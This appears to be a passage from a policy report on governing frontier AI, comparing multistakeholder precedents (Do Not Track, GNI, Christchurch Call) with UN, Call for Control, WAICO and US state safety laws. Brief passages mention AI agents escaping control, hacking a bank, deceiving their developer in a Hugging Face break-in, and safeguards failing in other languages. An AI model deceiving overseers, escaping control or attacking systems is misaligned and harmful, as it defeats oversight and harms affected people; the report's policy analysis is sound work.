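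Microsoft did the most damage to the talks when it decided in August 2012 to turn Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer. Advertisers had been willing to discuss a setting that few people would choose, but they were no longer willing to compromise once it could apply to roughly half of desktop users. But outside pressure could also help. Mayer noticed that advertisers hinted at concessions when browser makers looked ready to block tracking by technical means, whatever the group decided.

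The advertising alliance left the W3C group in September 2013. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), called the W3C a failed forum and quoted Mayer, who had already resigned: "This is not process: this is the absence of process." The group continued without an effective rule until January 2019, when Jia (2019) announced for the W3C that the group was closing because adoption had not proceeded.

Researchers, browser makers and publishers later created a very similar signal, Global Privacy Control. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, attributes its greater success to legal force. California requires businesses to treat the signal as a valid request not to sell or share a person's data, and in 2022 the state settled with the cosmetics retailer Sephora over a failure to honour the signal. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology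 Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) lists four more enforcement cases since July 2025, including one against Disney.

Compliance is still poor. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, used software to visit 11,708 websites. Of these, 3,566 appeared to sell or share personal data and kept a machine-readable record of visitors' choices. In April 2024, 45% of those sites fully honoured the signal, only slightly more than four months earlier. Later enforcement cases may have raised that figure. Even so, California got nearly half of these sites to honour a request that advertisers and privacy groups had tried for years to define without success.

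### The Global Network Initiative

In 2004 Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information that helped them jail the journalist Shi Tao. American lawmakers questioned Yahoo, Google and Microsoft about their work in China and considered a law to restrict it. In 2008 the three companies joined human rights groups, investors and academics in founding the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Its rules cover how members respond when governments demand users' data or the removal of content. For example, members should interpret such demands narrowly and look for ways to protect users if local law conflicts with human rights.

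The Global Network Initiative (GNI) checks whether companies try to keep these promises. According to its *Assessment FAQ*, an independent assessor examines each company's policies every two or three years and follows a set of real cases to see what staff did. GNI accredits the assessors and bars them from working for the company for a year afterwards. The company can correct errors and suggest redactions before the report reaches GNI's board, on which all four groups have seats. The board then decides whether the company has made "good-faith efforts" to follow GNI's principles and is improving. If not, the board can demand changes, put the company under special review or expel it.

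Every company passed the Global Network Initiative's (GNI) independent assessments in each of the first four rounds. In the fourth, 11 companies gave assessors thousands of pages of documents and 114 interviews, and the assessors reviewed 88 cases, an average of eight per company, according to *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). Some members receive thousands of government requests a year, and GNI acknowledges that it can't tell whether they handle each one properly.

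A perfect pass rate could mean that careful companies join or that the test is easy. Outsiders can't tell which, because the Global Network Initiative (GNI) combines or anonymises most of the cases it publishes. Its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledges that companies also withheld some information from assessors, citing the confidentiality of legal advice.

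Two civil society members left over problems like these. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had helped negotiate GNI's creation, resigned after Snowden's disclosures (EFF, 2013). It no longer believed that the companies could speak freely about their own security and privacy systems, because the US government had barred them from revealing important facts about surveillance. EFF didn't want to sign joint statements without knowing those facts. A human rights centre at New York University left in 2016. Its directors, Labowitz and Posner, wrote in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (2016) that GNI lacked the staff, money and governance structures it needed, and had agreed too soon on terms for admitting telecoms companies.

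GNI has nevertheless lasted eighteen years, and its latest round of assessments was due to cover fifteen companies. It has lasted partly because its rules often suit its members. A company that resists an improper demand for data protects its customers' trust, and it can resist more easily if competitors do the same. But Apple, Amazon, X and TikTok are not members. Customers can't easily tell which companies belong, so a company loses little by not joining.

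EFF's reason for leaving also applies to frontier AI. A charity on the board of an AI testing body could endorse a company's safety record without being allowed to see a classified test that the company's model had failed.

### After the Christchurch attack

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day. Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and President Macron of France launched the Christchurch Call. Governments promised to enforce their laws against terrorist content while respecting free expression, and companies promised to prevent people from uploading and spreading such content. Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight companies supported the Call at first, and dozens more governments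 joined later. The United States waited until 2021 to join because of concerns about free speech.

The companies did most of the technical work through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017. Its members already shared digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, which let each platform look for matching uploads without exchanging the files. After Christchurch, the companies turned GIFCT into a separate organisation with its own staff and set up an emergency procedure for attacks that people film and post. They first used the procedure in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

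Another attack tested the system in May 2022, when a gunman murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the shooting on Twitch. Twitch stopped the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, and GIFCT activated its procedure. But somebody had already copied the video, and one copy on Streamable, a smaller site, reportedly attracted more than three million views before the site removed it. The big platforms had become much faster, but the video could still spread through a single site that reacted slowly.

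Civil society groups complained about their role in the Christchurch Call from the beginning, because governments and companies had largely settled its text before most rights groups could comment. The organisers responded by creating an advisory network, through which such groups could criticise the work but not veto it. In 2024 New Zealand and France moved the project into a new charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation.

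GIFCT caused more distrust. Companies sit on its operating board, while governments, academics and charities belong to an advisory committee. In 2020 a coalition that included Human Rights Watch warned that officials on that committee could press companies to remove lawful speech without going to court. It also feared that automatic removal would destroy videos prosecutors might need as evidence of war crimes. Outsiders could not check the database for mistakes. Several rights groups decided not to join the committee, so GIFCT went without some of the critics best able to find them.

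Governments added legal requirements to voluntary action. Since June 2022, EU law has required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, with fines for persistent failure. The law covers small sites that never joined GIFCT if they offer services in the EU.

### Conditions for success, applied to frontier AI

The five cases differ enough to suggest some conditions for a multistakeholder rule to work. They are too few to prove exactly what makes one work, especially since ICANN and the IETF had several advantages at once.

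A multistakeholder body's rules hold only if those who stay outside it lose something. Greenspon (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, argues that an institution struggles to make meaningful rules if its members would do just as well with their "outside options", the alternatives to joining. Websites lose visitors if they reject modern encryption, but they could ignore Do Not Track and keep their advertising income.

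Frontier AI mostly fails this test, because a model can answer questions and write software whether or not its developer follows a safety standard. Suppose a developer earns $200 million a month from each new model, and a shared rule would delay every release by two months. Joining would cost it $400 million per model, while staying out might also win it customers from competitors that accept the delay. It would join only if staying out cost it more than joining, perhaps because governments and banks refused to buy uncertified models or insurers refused to cover them.

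AI agents may be an exception, because they need common ways to identify themselves and exchange information with websites. Developers have a commercial reason to adopt such standards, and an IETF-style group could build security checks into them. But some requests would still be easy to ignore. In 2025 the IETF started work on a way for websites to state whether AI developers may train models on their pages. Developers get more data if they disregard these statements, so unless the law requires compliance, they could ignore the standard as many websites ignored Do Not Track.

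Members also find it easier to keep a rule when they want the same result. No large platform wanted to host the Christchurch video, and sharing digital fingerprints of it required little of them. AI developers are in a similar position when they exchange warnings about jailbreaks or stolen models, but their interests conflict when a rule would decide which of them may release a more powerful model first. A multistakeholder body could reasonably begin with warnings, but success with those wouldn't show that it could enforce a delay in releasing a model.

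A further advantage of many IETF standards is that anyone can test whether two programs work together. GNI's assessors have to judge good faith, which is much harder for outsiders to confirm or dispute. Frontier AI has both kinds of rules. An outsider could check whether a company published its test results on time, and an inspector with access to the logs could check whether it reported an incident within five days. But it takes judgement to decide whether the company has made the risk of losing control of a model "acceptable", and the government institutes struggled to agree even on how to read scores. Early rules should therefore cover conduct that someone can verify, while researchers work on measuring the risk itself.

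Deadlines helped when missing them had consequences. ICANN's constituencies knew that the United States would keep its contract unless they produced an acceptable plan. The EU's code of practice for AI had a legal deadline. In the Do Not Track talks, by contrast, companies could go on tracking while the discussion lasted. Tene and Hughes recommend holding such talks under the threat of formal regulation, which would make stalling less attractive. For frontier AI, the EU can credibly make that threat for models sold in Europe, but the Paris Call sets no deadline.

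Some of the W3C's mistakes are easy to avoid. Tene and Hughes suggest agreeing on voting rules at the start, producing a draft early and letting a chair put decisions in writing. An AI body could also pay the expenses of charities and small companies, and appoint a technical panel to settle disputes about facts. These steps would show sooner whether a disagreement was about wording or money, but they would not make a developer accept a rule that threatened its business.

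It is less clear whether civil society needs a vote. The IETF reserves no seats for charities, and GIFCT's fingerprints work without their approval. A rule can hold without much civil society influence, but it may then suit the companies. Rights groups at GIFCT wanted someone to check for lawful videos that platforms had wrongly removed, which the platforms had little commercial reason to do. On an AI testing body, a few specific powers would be more useful to civil society members than a seat on an advisory committee. These could include the right to demand a second evaluation, see the evidence behind a pass and publish a dissent.

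The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which sets minimum working conditions on ships, offers a way to reduce what countries gain by staying out of an agreement. Governments, shipowners and seafarers' unions negotiated it. As Greenspon explains, it took effect only after at least 30 countries with a third of the world's shipping tonnage had ratified it, so the first countries to ratify didn't have to bear the costs alone. Members can also inspect foreign ships in their ports, including ships from countries that never ratified. Critics say the standards are too lax, which may be partly why so many countries accepted them.

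An AI agreement could copy both features. Developers would sign now, but their duties would begin only when companies responsible for, say, three-quarters of frontier training had joined, so careful developers wouldn't have to move first. Participating governments would then require the same tests of any outsider that wanted to sell a model in their markets, which would make refusing to join less profitable. The market rule wouldn't cover models that developers use only internally.

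## Which countries each kind of leader can bring in

A rule that keeps untested AI models off national markets works only if enough governments enforce it. Most developers could ignore the rule if only Iceland and Kenya enforced it, but few could if the EU, Japan and India all did. Nearly all the strongest models come from companies in the United States and China, so an experiment that included neither country would miss most of the systems it was meant to govern. An experiment with only those two would leave out more than three-quarters of the world's people.

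### Countries outside the main initiatives

In September 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 countries had joined none of them, including 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every country in the UN's Western group had joined at least one.

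Many more governments now take part in discussions of AI. At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, 2026). He presumably meant talks devoted to governing AI, since all UNESCO members had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

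A country has less influence when it attends a meeting than when it runs a test. Kenya is the only African member of the testing network of government institutes, and the network has no members from Latin America or the Caribbean.

These gaps also weaken the evidence. In November a UN scientific panel reported that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A tester in Port-au-Prince could discover in an afternoon that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Haitian Creole, which a developer in San Francisco may never notice.

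### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can come from the same country. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

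Two American and two Chinese scientists joined the panel anyway. The UN can therefore recruit experts from a country whose government objects, an advantage over a treaty body made up of official delegations. But the panel can only assess evidence that others provide. It cannot make OpenAI or DeepSeek hand over a model, and its mandate bars it from prescribing policy.

The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and has since started issuing shorter briefs. It must also present its findings at each meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a political forum that the General Assembly created at the same time. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recommends using the panel's science to guide the political talks.

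More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. *Dialogue as Governance* presents the event as a place where countries can compare their approaches to regulation and sometimes make them compatible.

They also found deep disagreement in the statements governments submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. The G77 and China bloc didn't mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Many delegations asked for some coordination of rules but offered few ideas about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace. The writers thought the Dialogue was most likely to produce commitments on access to AI, along with help for governments that want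 to set conditions on its use.

*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), another post from the New York University centre, explains that the UN has legitimacy because every country takes part on formally equal terms, but that including everyone makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all of them will accept. Child protection was one of the most common themes in Geneva. A shared limit on frontier models would be much harder to agree on, because it would burden a few countries heavily and most others not at all.

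The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people, and an industry body or a chip alliance would be unlikely to give it this role.

### A call without the main AI powers

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models with a group of other leaders. The text in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has three demands, each for a different audience:

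1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
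3. **UN member states** should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross thresholds of capability.

Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed, as did the president of the European Commission. Eleven are European countries, and the others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American, Caribbean or Pacific island country was on the original list, though other leaders can still add their names.

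*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. Their absence doesn't always mean they disagreed. Britain was planning to broker a global agreement, and it later backed the Paris Call, as did France and Japan. The American and Chinese absences matter more because the signatories want mandatory pre-deployment testing, but none of them governs a country where a leading developer is based.

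The signatories still have some leverage. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act against any company that sells a model in the EU. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only manufacturer of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the signatories made testing a condition of access to their markets or equipment, developers could not ignore the demand. So far the signatories have only asked for testing, and threatening to withhold chip-making machines would lead to a confrontation with Washington that few of them want.

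### Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). Guterres asked UN member states to start negotiating a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't afford to implement them.

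Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. That is very ambitious, given that the UN needed almost eleven months to go from creating the Global Dialogue to holding its first two-day meeting. He also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to keep to the deadline.

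The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants suggested that neighbouring countries pool AI chips. This would help those countries run their own models and tests, but it would not give them a say over what American or Chinese developers release.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was more direct about what a small country might demand. According to allAfrica, she agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to block the company's models in a crisis, and said this should be a condition of sale.

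The switch would help if a model that Barbadian hospitals used began to malfunction. It would do little about the hacked bank, because an agent running in Virginia could attack Barbados even if nobody in Barbados could use the model. Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer might stop selling there. The Caribbean countries would have more leverage if they demanded the same terms together, and more still if the EU or Brazil joined them. Compensation would require a court that could make the foreign company pay.

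### What Washington and Beijing want

Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected broad international governance of AI because he thinks it could slow America in its race with China. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "robust" regulation instead. Both report that he accepted AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management.

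China favours broad international institutions, including one that it hosts. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Chinese leaders had proposed it a year earlier. Its founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon (China Economic Review, 2026, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*). President Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

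WAICO has brought in countries that the Call for Control did not, and its members get practical benefits. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. But the organisation has not yet shown that it can examine a Chinese company's model or publish a result that embarrasses Beijing. The United States is unlikely to join a body based in Shanghai in any case. Kazakhstan's president supported both WAICO and the Call for Control, so governments don't have to treat them as rivals.

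The United States and China also talk directly, and they agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said such talks would help Washington understand China's advances and weaknesses. In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

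The two governments described even this modest agreement differently. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, still called it AI.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would make the dialogue a governance experiment if the two sides compared their results. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent instead emphasised military AI, saying both leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military decision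 that uses it (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted the countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention a military agreement, and neither account mentions any exchange of testing methods. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations can rent. The two governments can evidently talk about accidents while competing over chips, but a shared test would require them to reveal much more to each other.

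### How far companies and scientists can reach

Industry can bring in China to some extent. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, made similar safety promises through a Chinese industry alliance. So Chinese developers are willing to make such promises in public. But because the two sets of promises are separate, nobody is responsible for comparing how the companies carry them out, and no Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

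Chinese and Western scientists can meet more easily than government officials can. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Xue Lan, who has chaired a Chinese government committee on AI governance, has taken part. Chinese scientists can test an idea with their Western colleagues before either government has to defend it, but they can't commit the Chinese government to anything.

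A mixed body can recruit a company whose government stays away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, although the United States did not. By the Bridgetown summit, President Macron claimed the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He wanted to make market access conditional on accepting the Call's principles, which would give other companies a reason to sign.

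The table compares the main routes.

| Route | American participation | Chinese participation | Countries without frontier developers | What members do together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | Scientists on the panel, though the government voted against its members | Scientists and government | Nearly all can take part | Assess evidence and discuss priorities |
| Call for Control | None | None | A minority, mostly in Europe | Ask for testing, standards and a new institution |
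| US–China talks | Government | Government | None | Plan to share testing methods and incident alerts |
| WAICO | None | Government, as host | Many developing countries | Cooperate on AI development and governance |
| Seoul commitments | Most leading developers | Three developers | A few companies | Publish safety frameworks |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists | Scientists | Few | Propose limits on AI |
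| Paris Call | Companies | None | Several governments | Plan common tests and warnings |

Governments have the widest reach. Only they can bring in the Chinese state. Countries such as Ethiopia and Cameroon have joined WAICO, which states convened, but are missing from the founding lists of the company-led and mixed schemes. They may be missing because they have few AI companies to sign a pledge, and they may have joined WAICO for the training its host was offering, so their membership doesn't prove that they insist on state leadership.

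No government-led body has brought the United States, China and most developing countries into a joint experiment. The United States prefers small meetings where it keeps control of its own policy, while most developing countries want a forum where they can vote. A government that tries to satisfy both might end up with a meeting of all countries that makes no decisions.

### Few countries or many

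The writer Moisés Naím argued in 2009 that diplomats should bring together the smallest number of countries that could make a real difference to a problem, an approach he called minilateralism. Each extra government adds another set of interests, so a group of ten can usually revise a failed test sooner than a group of 193. This speed is a serious advantage when AI models change every few months.

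The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows how a small group can grow. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed on the first day in 1987. China and India stayed out because they didn't want to pay for replacing chemicals that rich countries had used for decades. The members were already restricting trade with outsiders when they agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member state now belongs.

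But the original group included the countries that made most of the damaging chemicals. The Protocol couldn't take effect until countries responsible for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals had ratified it. For frontier AI, an equivalent group would have to include the United States and almost certainly China. The signatories of the Call for Control are few enough to act quickly, but they don't include those two countries. The United States and China have agreed to much less in their own talks.

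Members of a small group may also put their own interests first. Washington and Beijing could agree to keep dangerous models away from criminals and also keep useful ones away from possible competitors. They might ignore a fault that appears only in Amharic. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity that could play a role like the ozone fund's, but countries will want a say in the rules as well as money.

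The number of countries needed at the start depends on the experiment. A test of AI safeguards across languages should include many countries from the start, because it relies on their native speakers for evidence. A channel for reporting AI incidents can start with two, since the United States and China can warn each other about an escaped AI agent without other countries' consent. They should still agree in advance to pass on any warning that affects another country, so that a bank in Barbados, for example, learns the same day if the agent is already in its systems.

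## Whether the first arrangement shapes what follows

If countries can easily replace their first AI testing body, they should let whoever is ready begin and fix the mistakes later. If the first body is likely to last for decades, it may be worth waiting a year or two for a better leader.

People who expect early arrangements to last argue that others come to depend on them. Suppose an industry body opens in 2027. By 2030 it might have 200 staff, tests that fifteen developers have built into their work, and auditors paid to certify the results. A government that wanted different tests would then face opposition from the staff, developers and auditors, even if the first tests were poor. Legislators also like to copy existing wording, because it saves time and companies already know how to comply with it.

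The opposing argument is that early arrangements are low-stakes trials, and that later lawmakers can keep what worked and drop the rest. Brookings similarly describes California's AI safety law as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without halting the technology's development.

### From company policies to state law

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework in which a frontier developer explained how it would test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At the Seoul summit, more companies promised to write one.

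California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have created a state board for frontier models and required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, returned with a much narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

California's SB 53 builds on what companies were already doing. According to its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers had made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all developers reported enough. The New York State Senate (2026) bill amending New York's RAISE Act repeats this finding almost word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which it based largely on the California and New York laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier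 AI* (2026).

All three laws require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework covering the same ten subjects. The table compares these subjects with the features that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found in twelve companies' frameworks.

| Feature | Companies with it (of 12) | What the state laws require |
|---|---|---|
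| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | An explanation of how the developer sets them |
| Security of model weights | 11 | An explanation, for unreleased models |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | An explanation |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Only an explanation of how the developer reviews its safeguards before release |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Nothing |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Nothing specific |
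| Set times for testing | 9 | Summaries of risk assessments at each release, and usually every three months for internal use |
| Oversight of the framework | 12 | Internal governance, plus yearly outside audits in Illinois |
| Updates | 12 | A yearly review, with reasons for any major change within 30 days |

The biggest omission is the promise to stop. A company may still put one in its framework, and because the laws require developers to follow their own frameworks, a state can fine the company for breaking it. But a company can also leave the promise out, or remove it later and publish a reason.

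A developer can also keep a promise out of the document that the law covers. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It also argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was in the voluntary policy, which the law may not cover.

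### What the states added and gave up

The main addition was enforcement. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Both states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, misleading the public or breaking its own framework. New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. The Illinois Senate's text of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, matches New York's deadlines and fines. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies that must publish a framework.

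Illinois also requires an independent audit every year. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Senate's text, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, although the developer can require that they be read on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework and has good internal controls, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company that promises little could pass easily.

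Legislators gave up a lot to get these laws. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes they made to satisfy opponents. They removed audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so loss of control over a model now counts only if it kills or injures somebody. The break-in at Hugging Face might therefore not have qualified, unless OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

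New York's original act banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version dropped the ban, the audit requirement and the act's own whistleblower protections, and reduced the fines.

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the think tank CSIS, compared nine frameworks, including six state bills and the EU's code of practice. It found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. All nine included a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. Although no one had put companies in charge, their practices had therefore become a model for lawmakers on two continents in about two years.

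This is good evidence that early formats last, but weaker evidence that they determine how strict the law will be. Opponents of SB 53 might have won the same concessions even if no company had written a framework. Illinois also brought back audits less than a year after California dropped them. The consultancy MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that campaigners had failed to keep audits in either earlier law.

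An early leader can also influence others by retreating from its commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI thinks it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. But it worries that other developers will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

### New names for the British and American institutes

Governments changed their own first arrangements much faster. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The government wanted the institute's work to support national security and its plans for economic growth.

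The American change followed an election. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would test for demonstrable dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, examine foreign models, and resist foreign rules it considered burdensome for American companies.

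No statute fixed either institute's mission, so ministers could change it with an announcement. The British institute dropped its work on bias almost immediately, despite support for that work. Both institutes kept testing models for dangerous abilities because the new governments wanted it too. CAISI kept the arrangements it had made under its old name to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CSIS reports that CAISI made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

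A government can therefore redirect a public institute quickly, which is useful if the first plan was wrong. This flexibility also means another country can't count on the institute to keep doing work they agreed to share.

### How the Global Partnership on AI was absorbed

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) kept its original restrictions for longer. Canada and France proposed it in 2017, apparently as an AI counterpart to the UN's climate science panel, and launched it with other governments in June 2020. The Trump administration was sceptical and demanded a limit on its work. Under its founding terms, GPAI would focus on applying existing principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy".

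Backovsky and Bryson report in *Going Nuclear?* that for at least three years the steering committee took this to mean that its experts couldn't study AI governance at all. The administration that had asked for the limit left office after seven months, but the committee kept its interpretation. Experts chose their own projects, often with little contact with the governments that had nominated them, and mostly produced reports. They sat in the audience at the first two annual meetings. Bryson was one of the first experts, so this is partly a frustrated participant's account, although Backovsky and Bryson also say some experts did excellent work.

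By 2024 GPAI's members had struggled for years with its unclear mandate and uncertain budget. The OECD already hosted its secretariat and ran a similar network of AI experts. In July GPAI and the OECD merged their work into a single partnership of 44 countries. The partnership kept GPAI's name and much of its membership and expert community, but GPAI no longer had a separate programme.

GPAI partly supports the claim that first arrangements last. Governments absorbed the organisation after only four years, but one restrictive sentence had shaped its work for most of that time. Governments might have rewritten that sentence if a review had been scheduled for 2021, when a new American administration was in office.

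### Expiry dates and handovers

People who want to start quickly often propose that the first leader later hand over to another. Hassabis would begin with voluntary tests at an industry-funded body and make them compulsory later, but he sets no date. Illinois is doing roughly the reverse, passing a law first and leaving much of the checking to private auditors from 2028. The United States supervised ICANN for eighteen years before giving up that role. Harris and Deb want foundations to pay for an interim institution until governments can agree on a permanent one. Asilomar's rules similarly passed from scientists to a public agency.

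Each sequence needs different clauses to keep the first stage from becoming permanent by default.

| First stage | Next stage | Clauses to write at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Companies run the tests | A public regulator takes over | A fixed takeover date, and contracts that let the regulator receive every test, result and incident report |
| A government runs the tests | Private evaluators do some of them | Published conditions for delegation, regular checks, and a right to take the work back; the government keeps the data and some of its own testers |
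| Foundations fund an interim body | Governments set up a permanent one | Closure after three years or when the new body opens, whichever comes first; records and willing staff move across |
| Governments, companies and charities run a joint pilot | The members extend, change or end it | An outside review after one year, using measures they chose beforehand; the pilot ends unless they vote to renew it |

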